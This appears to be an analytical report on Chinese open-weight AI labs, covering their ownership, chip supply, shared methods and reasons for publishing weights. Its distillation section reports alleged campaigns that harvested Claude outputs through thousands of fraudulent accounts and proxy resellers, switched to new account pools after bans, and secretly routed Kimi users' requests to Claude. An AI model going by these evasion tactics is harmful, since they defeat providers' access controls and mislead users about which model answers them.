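Alibaba and Tencent invested in both Z.ai and MiniMax before the two companies went public. Z.ai's backers in a 2023 funding round also included Ant, Meituan and Xiaomi, which all now publish their own models. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in Z.ai in 2025. A group around Z.ai's founders is its largest shareholder but doesn't own a majority. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, holds shares with extra votes, so he can keep control with a much smaller stake than he would otherwise need.

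The remaining labs are divisions of large companies, where the parent's management decides what to publish. Alibaba's shares are widely held. *阿里股权曝光* (雷建平, 2026) cites Alibaba's latest annual report, which shows that chairman Joe Tsai is the largest shareholder in management, with 1.5%. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of 18 senior figures including Jack Ma, holds the power and has the right to nominate most of the board. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba's chief scientist, recently joined the partnership.

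Tencent's largest shareholder, the Dutch-listed investment company Prosus, owns a little under a quarter of the company, but Tencent's management runs the business. The founders Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Wang Xing of Meituan and Robin Li of Baidu all hold shares with extra votes.

Ant's independence is the hardest to judge. No single shareholder has controlled the company since Jack Ma gave up control in 2023. Alibaba owns about a third of it, which is enough to block major changes but not to appoint the management.

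### Who has invested in whom

The table shows the investors that matter most for the count. The DeepSeek percentages are estimates based on the reported amounts and partnership shares. "Yes" means the investor has invested at some point but may have since sold some or all of its shares. A dash means no known stake.

| Investor | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Yes, about 36% in March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
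| Tencent | About 4%, no votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meituan | About 0.5%, no votes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ant Group | – | – | Yes | – |
| Xiaomi | – | – | Yes | – |
| China Mobile (state-owned) | About 1.3%, no votes | Yes | – | – |
| State funds | National AI fund, about 0.25%, with votes | Social security fund vehicle | City funds | – |

Tencent appears in every column. Alibaba appears in all but DeepSeek's, where neither it nor Ant is among the 31 second-round investors. IDG Capital and CPE have stakes in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Because many of these investors own stakes in competing labs, they may care less about which lab wins than about whether the whole group makes money. If the same few investors came to see open weights as a threat to all the labs' revenue, they could urge several labs at once to hold back their weights, though no report shows them doing so.

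### The recount

Grouping the labs by controller barely changes the counts. The six labs in the middle count (Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Ant) are all managed separately. The loose count, which adds Alibaba, MiniMax and Meituan, stays at nine, or falls to eight if Alibaba's one-third stake in Ant counts as control. The state doesn't control any of these labs through its shares, though it may have power over them as a regulator.

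The stricter assumption is that Alibaba can stop Ant, and that Alibaba and Tencent can each stop any startup they have invested in, however small the stake. Meituan counts as independent of Tencent because Tencent, once its largest shareholder, distributed most of its stake to Tencent's own shareholders in 2023.

| Who decides to stop publication | Left of the middle count | Left of the loose count |
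|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 3 (Tencent, DeepSeek, Xiaomi) | 4 (the same three and Meituan) |
| Tencent | 2 (Xiaomi, Ant) | 4 (the same two, Alibaba and Meituan) |
| Both | 1 (Xiaomi) | 2 (Xiaomi, Meituan) |

On this assumption, Tencent affects the middle count more than Alibaba does because it has a stake in DeepSeek. The strict count would fall to zero if either company objected, since both have invested in Moonshot.

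The assumption is clearly wrong for DeepSeek, where Tencent has about 4% and no votes. If DeepSeek is not counted in Tencent's group, three labs are outside that group instead of two, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi are outside both Tencent's and Alibaba's groups. The assumption could hold for Moonshot, because Alibaba once had a large stake and the terms are unknown.

### Whether Alibaba uses its stake

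Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described the release as making Moonshot's flagship available for independent deployment. Alibaba kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed that same month. It had some reason to object to Moonshot's release, since a strong model that other companies can host competes with the one Alibaba sells. If Alibaba wanted fewer strong open models and had the power to stop Moonshot, this was an obvious time to use that power.

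But Alibaba might have had the power and not wanted to use it. As a shareholder, it gains when Moonshot's Kimi becomes popular. It also profits as a supplier. The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* mentions a reported deal that gives Moonshot access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. Such a deal could give Alibaba influence over Moonshot that shareholder lists don't show.

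A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how much the release should lower the estimated chance that Alibaba can stop Moonshot from releasing a model. Suppose that chance was 50% beforehand, and that there was a 60% chance Alibaba would allow the release if it could stop it. After the release, the chance that Alibaba has this power is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or about 38%. Moonshot also published K3 in July, when Alibaba was already keeping its most capable model closed. Counting that as a second, independent test lowers the figure to 26%. The tests aren't really independent, because whatever made Alibaba content in July probably still applied in November, so the right figure is between 26% and 38%.

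Ant also released the weights of a new Ling model in October, although Alibaba is by far its most important shareholder. There is no comparable test for Tencent, because it publishes its own Hy4 openly and open releases by the startups it has backed don't go against its policy. Tencent might still press them to stop if it changed that policy.

### Limits on who may fund the labs

In April, Chinese regulators told several technology companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. They also told ByteDance not to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. The United States had limited American investment in some Chinese AI companies earlier in the year, so an American fund may now need to satisfy both governments.

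Moonshot also had to move its ownership from an overseas holding company to mainland China to get approval for its listing. Many Chinese startups use such holding companies to make it easier for foreign funds to invest. 經濟通's *「AI六小虎」月之暗面據報將拆除紅籌架構，為港上市鋪路* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in May that Moonshot planned to become a joint venture so that funds investing in dollars could stay invested. The April instruction and the restructuring thus restrict new American money more than they remove existing foreign investors.

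Separate rules that took effect on 1 June make it harder for a lab to escape such controls by moving abroad. According to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), the authorities can review overseas investments and transfers of technology or staff on security grounds. The rules mainly cover what Chinese companies and investors send abroad, not who may buy into a lab in China.

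At meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce during the summer, officials raised possible limits on who can fund Chinese AI startups, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This claim comes from one unnamed source, who did not specify which investors the limits would cover. The story has stronger sourcing for its statements that the scope of the wider restrictions was still under discussion and that it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

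If the limits covered only foreigners, the labs would depend more on the Chinese investors they already share. This shift may have begun. Moonshot took money from China Mobile and Meituan in May, and in July a social security fund vehicle joined its shareholders, as 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reports. State-linked investors' share of DeepSeek's funding rose sharply between its two rounds, but DeepSeek had taken no outside money before June, so its case is weak evidence of whether Chinese investors are replacing foreign ones. A limit on investment by large Chinese technology companies would instead weaken Alibaba's and Tencent's ties to the startups, which would then look for money elsewhere, quite possibly from the state.

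## Chips, methods and training data that the labs share

The labs have separate owners, but they are not independent if they all need the same things to build a model. An event that cut off their chips could leave all of them without a frontier-class model to publish, even if they wanted to keep publishing. A shared input creates this risk if one event could remove it for many labs and they would need a long time to replace it. Chips fit that description better than the other shared inputs, which are published methods and, according to American companies and agencies, training data taken from American models.

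### Where the chips come from

Labs train and run their models on AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use most for training. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China, and China requires companies to seek approval before importing the chips Nvidia may sell. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, gives market-share figures for the first half of 2026 from the market research company IDC. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025.

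| Supplier | Share of shipments, 2025 | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | About 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | – | 3% |
| All suppliers, number of chips | About 4 million | 2.008 million |

The 2025 shares for Chinese suppliers are their shipments divided by the total.

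Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. China's effective number of chip suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would make the market as concentrated as it is, rose from about 2.8 in 2025 to between 4.2 and 4.9 in the first half of 2026. The range depends on how many companies share the fifth of the market missing from the table. Without Nvidia, China would have lost a smaller share of its new chips in 2026 than a year before, but it would have lost a larger share without Huawei.

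These figures, though, count a chip that is only good for running finished models the same as one that can train new ones. GPU shipments fell 26%, to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators, which include chips designed for narrower tasks such as running trained models, rose nearly 80%, to 1.016 million. Labs also keep using the chips they already have, and Nvidia supplied about 2.9 million of the 6 million accelerators counted over the eighteen months that the two sets of figures cover. IDC did not specify whether its count includes banned Nvidia chips smuggled into the country.

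The Chinese chip suppliers Huawei and Cambricon design their own chips but depend largely on the same company, SMIC, to make them, so both would suffer if SMIC lost access to foreign equipment or parts. In April, DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimated that Chinese suppliers would ship 2.123 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, more than double the year before, and that Huawei would take more than half of the domestic market. The Chinese suppliers' total shipments would still be only about 13% of the world market.

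If all Nvidia sales to China ended tomorrow, the labs would still have the chips they own and could keep releasing models for a while, but later models would come more slowly. According to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot improved on K3 by using significantly more computing power in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. A lab with half the computing power could do the same work in roughly twice the time. IDC does not expect such a cut-off. It forecasts that GPU shipments will fall only 9% in 2026, which implies a recovery in the second half.

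### Labs that rent from a rival

A shortage would affect some labs more than others. Alibaba and Baidu each have a chip business and a cloud business, which rents out computing power. Tencent also has a large cloud business but buys most of its chips from others. DeepSeek uses computing clusters that it and High-Flyer built. Xiaomi can turn to Kingsoft Cloud, whose chairman, Lei Jun, founded Xiaomi, and Ant can turn to Alibaba. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, some of which build competing models.

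Moonshot's reported deal for about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba is the most important case, because Moonshot is the only lab in the strict count. Alibaba earns money by renting chips to Moonshot while they are plentiful, but in a shortage, every chip Moonshot rents is one that Alibaba's own Qwen team cannot use. Alibaba could delay the next Kimi model without a vote on Moonshot's board, by declining to renew a contract or offering less capacity. Moonshot could then try Tencent, Huawei or a data centre abroad, but other customers who had lost capacity would be trying them too. A chip shortage could therefore remove the strongest open-weight lab first and leave the labs with their own clouds in a better position.

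Domestic chips can already run the models. According to IT之家, Huawei announced on 4 November, the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, that they would run on several of its Ascend systems. Two days later, the chipmaker Moore Threads announced the same for its S5000 card, with basic processing of text and images. Both announcements concern inference, which means running a finished model. They show that Chinese users could keep using K3.1 Pro without Nvidia, but not that Moonshot could train its successor on Chinese chips at the same speed.

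### How a method spreads

A lab that publishes a model's weights usually also reveals much of the model's design, which other developers can read in the code that runs the weights and often in a technical paper. Z.ai and Moonshot have both adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA) this way in models of their own.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier parts of a text matter for the next token. Ordinarily, the model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of L tokens therefore takes about L²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in September 2025 in its experimental model V3.2-Exp. A small component that takes little compute first gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. The model then makes the full comparison only with the highest-scoring tokens, at most 2,048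 in that version. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of about 31, from about 8.2 billion to at most 262 million. The real saving is smaller because the rough scoring still covers every earlier token.

Z.ai used DSA in GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5 appeared in February 2026, less than five months after DeepSeek published the method. Moonshot took about a year to adopt DSA. Its K3.1 Pro combines DSA layers with layers of KDA, Moonshot's own form of linear attention. KDA keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is. The summary can lose details, but the DSA layers can still look them up in the text. This combination suits K3.1 Pro, which accepts up to a million tokens at once.

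Besides DeepSeek's work, any lab can use slime, the reinforcement learning software that Z.ai publishes. Shared methods also save chipmakers work. Huawei's engineers reused what they had built for KDA in K3 and had to add support for DSA, while Moore Threads also adapted its software to DSA. Much of that work should carry over to the next model that uses either method.

DeepSeek cannot take back DSA or the weights it has released. If it stopped publishing, Z.ai and Moonshot would keep every method they had already adopted and lose only future ones. To estimate roughly how much that might matter, suppose six labs each find one improvement a year, and each improvement cuts the computing needed for a given result by 10%.

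| Who publishes methods | Computing each lab needs after a year, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.9⁶ = 53% |
| Five of the six | 0.9⁵ = 59% for the five, 53% for the one that stopped |
| None | 90% |

If one lab stops publishing, the other five need about 11% more computing than they otherwise would. If all six stop, each needs about 69% more. These figures are invented, and DeepSeek has probably contributed more than a sixth of the useful ideas, so losing its papers would set the others back more than the table shows. The model also leaves out American and university research, and staff who carry ideas between labs, all of which would reduce the loss. Even so, one lab's withdrawal would probably slow the others by weeks or a few months, while a general retreat from publishing would do far more damage.

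The table also suggests why a lab might be tempted to stop publishing, since it could still use the other labs' methods without sharing its own. A lab could also keep its weights private but continue to publish papers. The other labs would then lose little, but people who wanted to download the model couldn't.

### Training on American models

Labs routinely distil their own large models by training smaller, cheaper models on the large models' answers. American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing this with American models, without permission and through false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

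In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba of stealing Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges, made from 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of secretly using Claude, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives the volumes for several.

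| Lab | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |
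| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – | – |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping dates, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The periods differ so much in length that comparing the labs also requires daily averages. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high, at least in those two weeks.

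OpenAI has made a similar accusation without a comparable count. In February it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to a contributor to Just Security. In April the White House warned that such campaigns give foreign labs AI capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies, which Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

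China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published in June. The article quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who said Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

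The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate. They disagree about permission and false accounts. Anthropic has direct evidence on those points, such as account records and request metadata, and says it identified the labs with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic also competes with these labs and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it gains if people believe the labs' progress depends on its models.

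### How much distillation adds

Anthropic can count the exchanges but cannot see how much each one improved a Chinese model. It says its research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. The US agencies go further, claiming in a passage quoted by CyberScoop that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

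A published experiment supports the more modest claim. For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways and tested both versions on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47%, while the version fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers, scored 72.6%. Several of the alleged campaigns collected many times more than 800,000 exchanges. But R1 is about twenty times as large as the Qwen model, and a lab whose model is close to Claude in ability has less to gain from Claude's answers.

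If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges contain about 7 billion tokens. Z.ai pretrained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, about 4,000 times as many. Distillation therefore cannot replace the main training run, even if a small amount of well-chosen data makes a large difference after pretraining. The labs' results also don't follow the number of exchanges. Moonshot had about 15% as many as Alibaba over the same three months and has published a much stronger open model, though Alibaba keeps its best model closed. Tencent, which is second on the index, appears on neither Anthropic's list nor the agencies' list. Calling distillation "core" therefore seems too strong for the labs as a group, but it probably helps several of them stay close to the closed models, especially in coding and other long tasks.

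Anthropic says in its report that Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. According to Infobae, this happened to about 300,000 requests in ten days. If a tester's requests were among them, the resulting score would partly measure Claude. Because Kimi's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can check by running the model without Moonshot's servers and comparing the results.

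### Whether American labs can cut it off

If distillation matters even moderately, blocking it effectively would set back several labs at once. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, four of the six labs in the middle count, are on Anthropic's list. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the proxy services that resell access to American models each serve many customers. Closing one such service could therefore affect several labs on the same day.

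Blocking accounts had achieved little by the summer of 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek were far higher in September than in February, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Labs can also buy saved conversations from resellers without sending a request themselves.

Stronger protection on individual models may work better against distillation. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, which was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable proved harder. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public could not use. Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, since a lab only needs a model's answers. To prevent it, an American company would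 have to limit who can use its model, and would lose customers as a result.

Anthropic argues that labs need advanced chips to use distilled data at scale, so chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. The effect of losing access to Claude is less certain, because a lab could use any spare computing power to generate more training data itself.

### What happened when Washington sanctioned one lab

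In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise China's military. The listing tests whether pressure on a single company can stop it. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, including many foreign products made with American technology, and the department often refuses. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

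Z.ai continued to release models, with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.3 by August. GLM-5 scored 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 47 and close behind two closed models, GPT-5.2 at 51 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. By that measure, Z.ai had the best open-weight model in the world thirteen months after the listing. It published the weights under the MIT licence on Hugging Face, an American platform.

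Z.ai's computing power does not seem to have shrunk either. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. GLM-4.5 had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, while GLM-5 had 40 billion and 28.5 trillion. By that rule, Z.ai used about 55% more computing to pretrain GLM-5 than GLM-4.5, which it had released seven months earlier.

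The US government's listing of Z.ai in January 2025 is unlikely to explain why the lab was well behind Moonshot by November 2026. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which the government did not list that month, were within two points of Z.ai. Z.ai might have done better without the listing, though.

However, the listing was a mild test because it added little to the American chip controls that already applied to every Chinese lab. Z.ai could still rent computing power from Chinese cloud companies and use whatever other labs published, including DSA.

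Huawei fared worse. The United States put it on the same list in 2019 and in 2020 extended the rules to foreign factories that use American technology. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips, and no Chinese manufacturer could immediately replace it. Huawei's phone business shrank drastically, and it had no new advanced phone chip until SMIC made one in 2023. In 2026 Huawei supplied more than a quarter of China's AI accelerators. Losing an input it could not replace set Huawei back about three years, a delay that would be very damaging to an AI lab whose models become outdated within months.

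## Why labs publish their weights and what they have begun to hold back

A lab with independent owners and enough chips may still decide that publishing its weights is unprofitable. Other companies can host an open model and charge for access, so its developer loses some of the revenue it could have earned. The benefits of publishing depend on the developer's business, and so does the chance that it will stop. In November 2026, Alibaba kept its new flagship closed, while Moonshot and Tencent published theirs after limiting what the models had learned about hacking.

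### What startups gain

A free model can introduce a little-known startup to developers who would never have signed up for its paid service. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said that open licensing, low prices and the option to self-host would help the company attract developers and businesses worldwide, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. He also warned that regulation and distrust of Chinese products could limit adoption abroad. Open weights partly address that distrust, because a company that runs Kimi on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to China.

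Moonshot's licence suggests that the company cares about recognition. It requires the largest products built on Moonshot's models to display the Kimi name. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests this condition may reflect concern about American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it. Undisclosed use saves those companies money but gives Moonshot no publicity.

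Foreign governments have become users too. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) mentions that Singapore's national AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen, and that Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer a model that no foreign company can switch off. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its praise for these releases shows that publishing also earned labs official approval, at least in July 2026.

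A foreign ban on Chinese models would remove much of this gain. David Nicholson, an analyst at Futurum Group, compared K2's pricing to dumping (selling abroad below cost), a common reason for trade restrictions. Success could also weaken a lab's motive to release open models. Once a lab is famous, another open release adds less to its reputation, and the lab could keep its next flagship closed while its older open models still bring it publicity.

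DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview. He said engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, so publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent. But a lab can get most of this benefit from papers alone, so recruitment is a weak reason to publish a flagship model's weights. This reason would be even weaker if rivals used the papers to decide whom to hire away.

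### Publishing when chips are scarce

Scientific American reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still published the weights by 27 July, as planned. Other companies could then use their own chips to serve the customers Moonshot couldn't. DeepSeek has had similar trouble. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, calls computing power a weakness of startups like DeepSeek and cites a notice in which OpenCode, an open-source coding project, warned that users of DeepSeek's V4 Flash might see errors because of record traffic.

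A lab loses less by publishing its weights when it has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its model. Suppose it can serve 100,000 paying customers but 150,000 want to sign up. If it publishes the weights and 40,000 of them go to other hosts, it still fills every place. If it later has enough chips for 200,000 customers, publishing the next model would leave it with 110,000 customers instead of 150,000. A lab that gets the chips it wants might therefore become less willing to publish.

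Moonshot can also make money when its models run on other companies' chips, because its licence requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* compares this approach with Meta's licence for Llama. If those agreements bring in enough money, Moonshot can keep publishing its weights even when it has spare capacity.

Moonshot also has the strongest reasons to stop publishing its weights. In November it was 11 points ahead of the next open-weight lab, so if it had kept K3.1 Pro closed, customers who wanted that level of performance would have had to pay Moonshot or an American company. Moonshot has filed to list in Hong Kong, and public shareholders will want revenue to grow. DeepSeek or Z.ai would gain less by closing its model, because customers could switch to an open model that is about as good.

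### What the large companies gain

Alibaba earns money from open models through its cloud business. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run Qwen models locally also need cloud computing once they build a product for many users. By then, Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue had grown at triple-digit rates for nine consecutive quarters. Open models may not have caused this growth, since American cloud companies also grew quickly while selling mostly closed models.

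Wu's argument works better for small models than for a flagship. A developer might start with a small Qwen model on a laptop and later rent servers from Alibaba. Someone who wants to run a model with trillions of parameters needs a data centre from the start, and can choose a competitor's. Alibaba keeps all the revenue from a closed flagship but only some of the hosting revenue from an open one.

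Tencent has less to lose from publishing its weights because it also sells services built around AI models. It offers an office assistant, WorkBuddy, which it says handled more than nine billion task requests between March and late October. Exame reported that Tencent's TokenHub service gives companies access to its own models and other developers' models. Tencent can therefore make money even if a customer prefers DeepSeek. It might reconsider publishing weights if Hy4 or a successor became so good that customers came to Tencent mainly to use it.

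Xiaomi sells phones, cars and household appliances, and a good model can make those products more attractive even if the model itself earns nothing. Outside developers who build on Xiaomi's MiMo models may also write software that works well on its devices. This explanation is inferred from what Xiaomi sells, not from a company statement. But other phone makers can download MiMo too, so if AI features became a main reason to choose one phone over another, Xiaomi would want to keep its best features to itself.

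### Alibaba's closed and open flagships

Sources disagree about when Alibaba first kept its top model proprietary. Webster, in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, dates this to the spring of 2026, while Jordamøn dates it to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, as though those had been open.

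Alibaba's own pages show that it kept flagship models closed earlier than all three accounts suggest. In early 2025, Liu's *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Max Secures Top Rankings in Chatbot Arena* called Qwen2.5-Max the company's latest proprietary model. The launch post from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offered it only through an API and a chat service. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* described the next Max model as the company's "largest and most capable model to date" and again offered only an API and chat. When Alibaba published the weights of a model of this class in August 2026, Qwen stated in the model card that this was the first time.

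| Date | Flagship | Weights | Open models released around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-1M |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | – |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, in a text-only version | Qwen3.8-27B |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Smaller Qwen4 models promised |

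Alibaba has sometimes overstated how open its models are. In July 2025, while Qwen2.5-Max was still closed, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said the Qwen family had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

The confusion is understandable, because Alibaba's open models were sometimes as good as its closed ones. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* noted that the closed Qwen3-Max scored just behind the smaller, open Qwen3-235B-A22B on Artificial Analysis' index. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 openly and claimed that it could beat GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus at some tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026). That release contradicts Jordamøn's claim that every frontier model since September 2025 had been available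 only through the API.

In the spring, Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and an image model within three days, all without weights. It was now closing models outside the Max line, as it had already done with its WAN video models, which were open up to version 2.2 and closed from version 2.5. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". On 17 April it published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, and three days later it launched the much stronger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reported. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* confirms that its weights were also closed.

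### The open release of Qwen3.8

Qwen3.8-Max broke this pattern. Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter model about a week after Moonshot published K3 on 27 July 2026. It released the weights within another week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Lv gives commercial reasons for the decision. Other Chinese companies had gained market share with cheap open models, and Alibaba wanted more influence over the software people were building for AI agents. Alibaba also had less to protect, since customers who wanted a very strong open model could already download K3.

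Alibaba reserved some features for its paid hosted version, which accepts images as well as text, can answer without reasoning first and comes with built-in tools. The open version handles only text and always reasons before it answers.

The open model was nevertheless close to the best closed ones by Alibaba's own measurements. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.6, compared with 84.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 67.7, far behind Claude Fable 5 at 80.0 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6.

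This release probably raises the middle count from six labs to seven by adding Alibaba. In November, Alibaba falls below that count's threshold of 23 points on the Intelligence Index only if Qwen3.8 27B, which scores 20, represents its open models. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model is about ninety times as large and almost certainly scores above 23. Alibaba doesn't pass the strict test, because none of its models is among Artificial Analysis' four best open-weight models.

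### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Like Qwen3.8-Max, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Alibaba promised smaller open models from the Qwen4 series "soon". It gave no names, sizes, licence or date for them, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

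The commercial explanation fits Alibaba's record best. The company aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which Jordamøn calculates would take growth of more than 40% a year. Liu reports in *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip* that in May, Wu expected annual recurring revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and reach 30 billion by the end of the year. Alibaba can't triple that revenue in half a year if many customers run its best model elsewhere. By keeping its flagship closed and releasing smaller models for free, it also keeps developers who might later become paying customers.

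Protecting a technical lead seems a less likely motive, because Qwen4-Max didn't have much of a lead over Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. On DeepSWE, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and K3.1 Pro scored 75.5 in Alibaba's own tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and K3.1 Pro scored 67.2.

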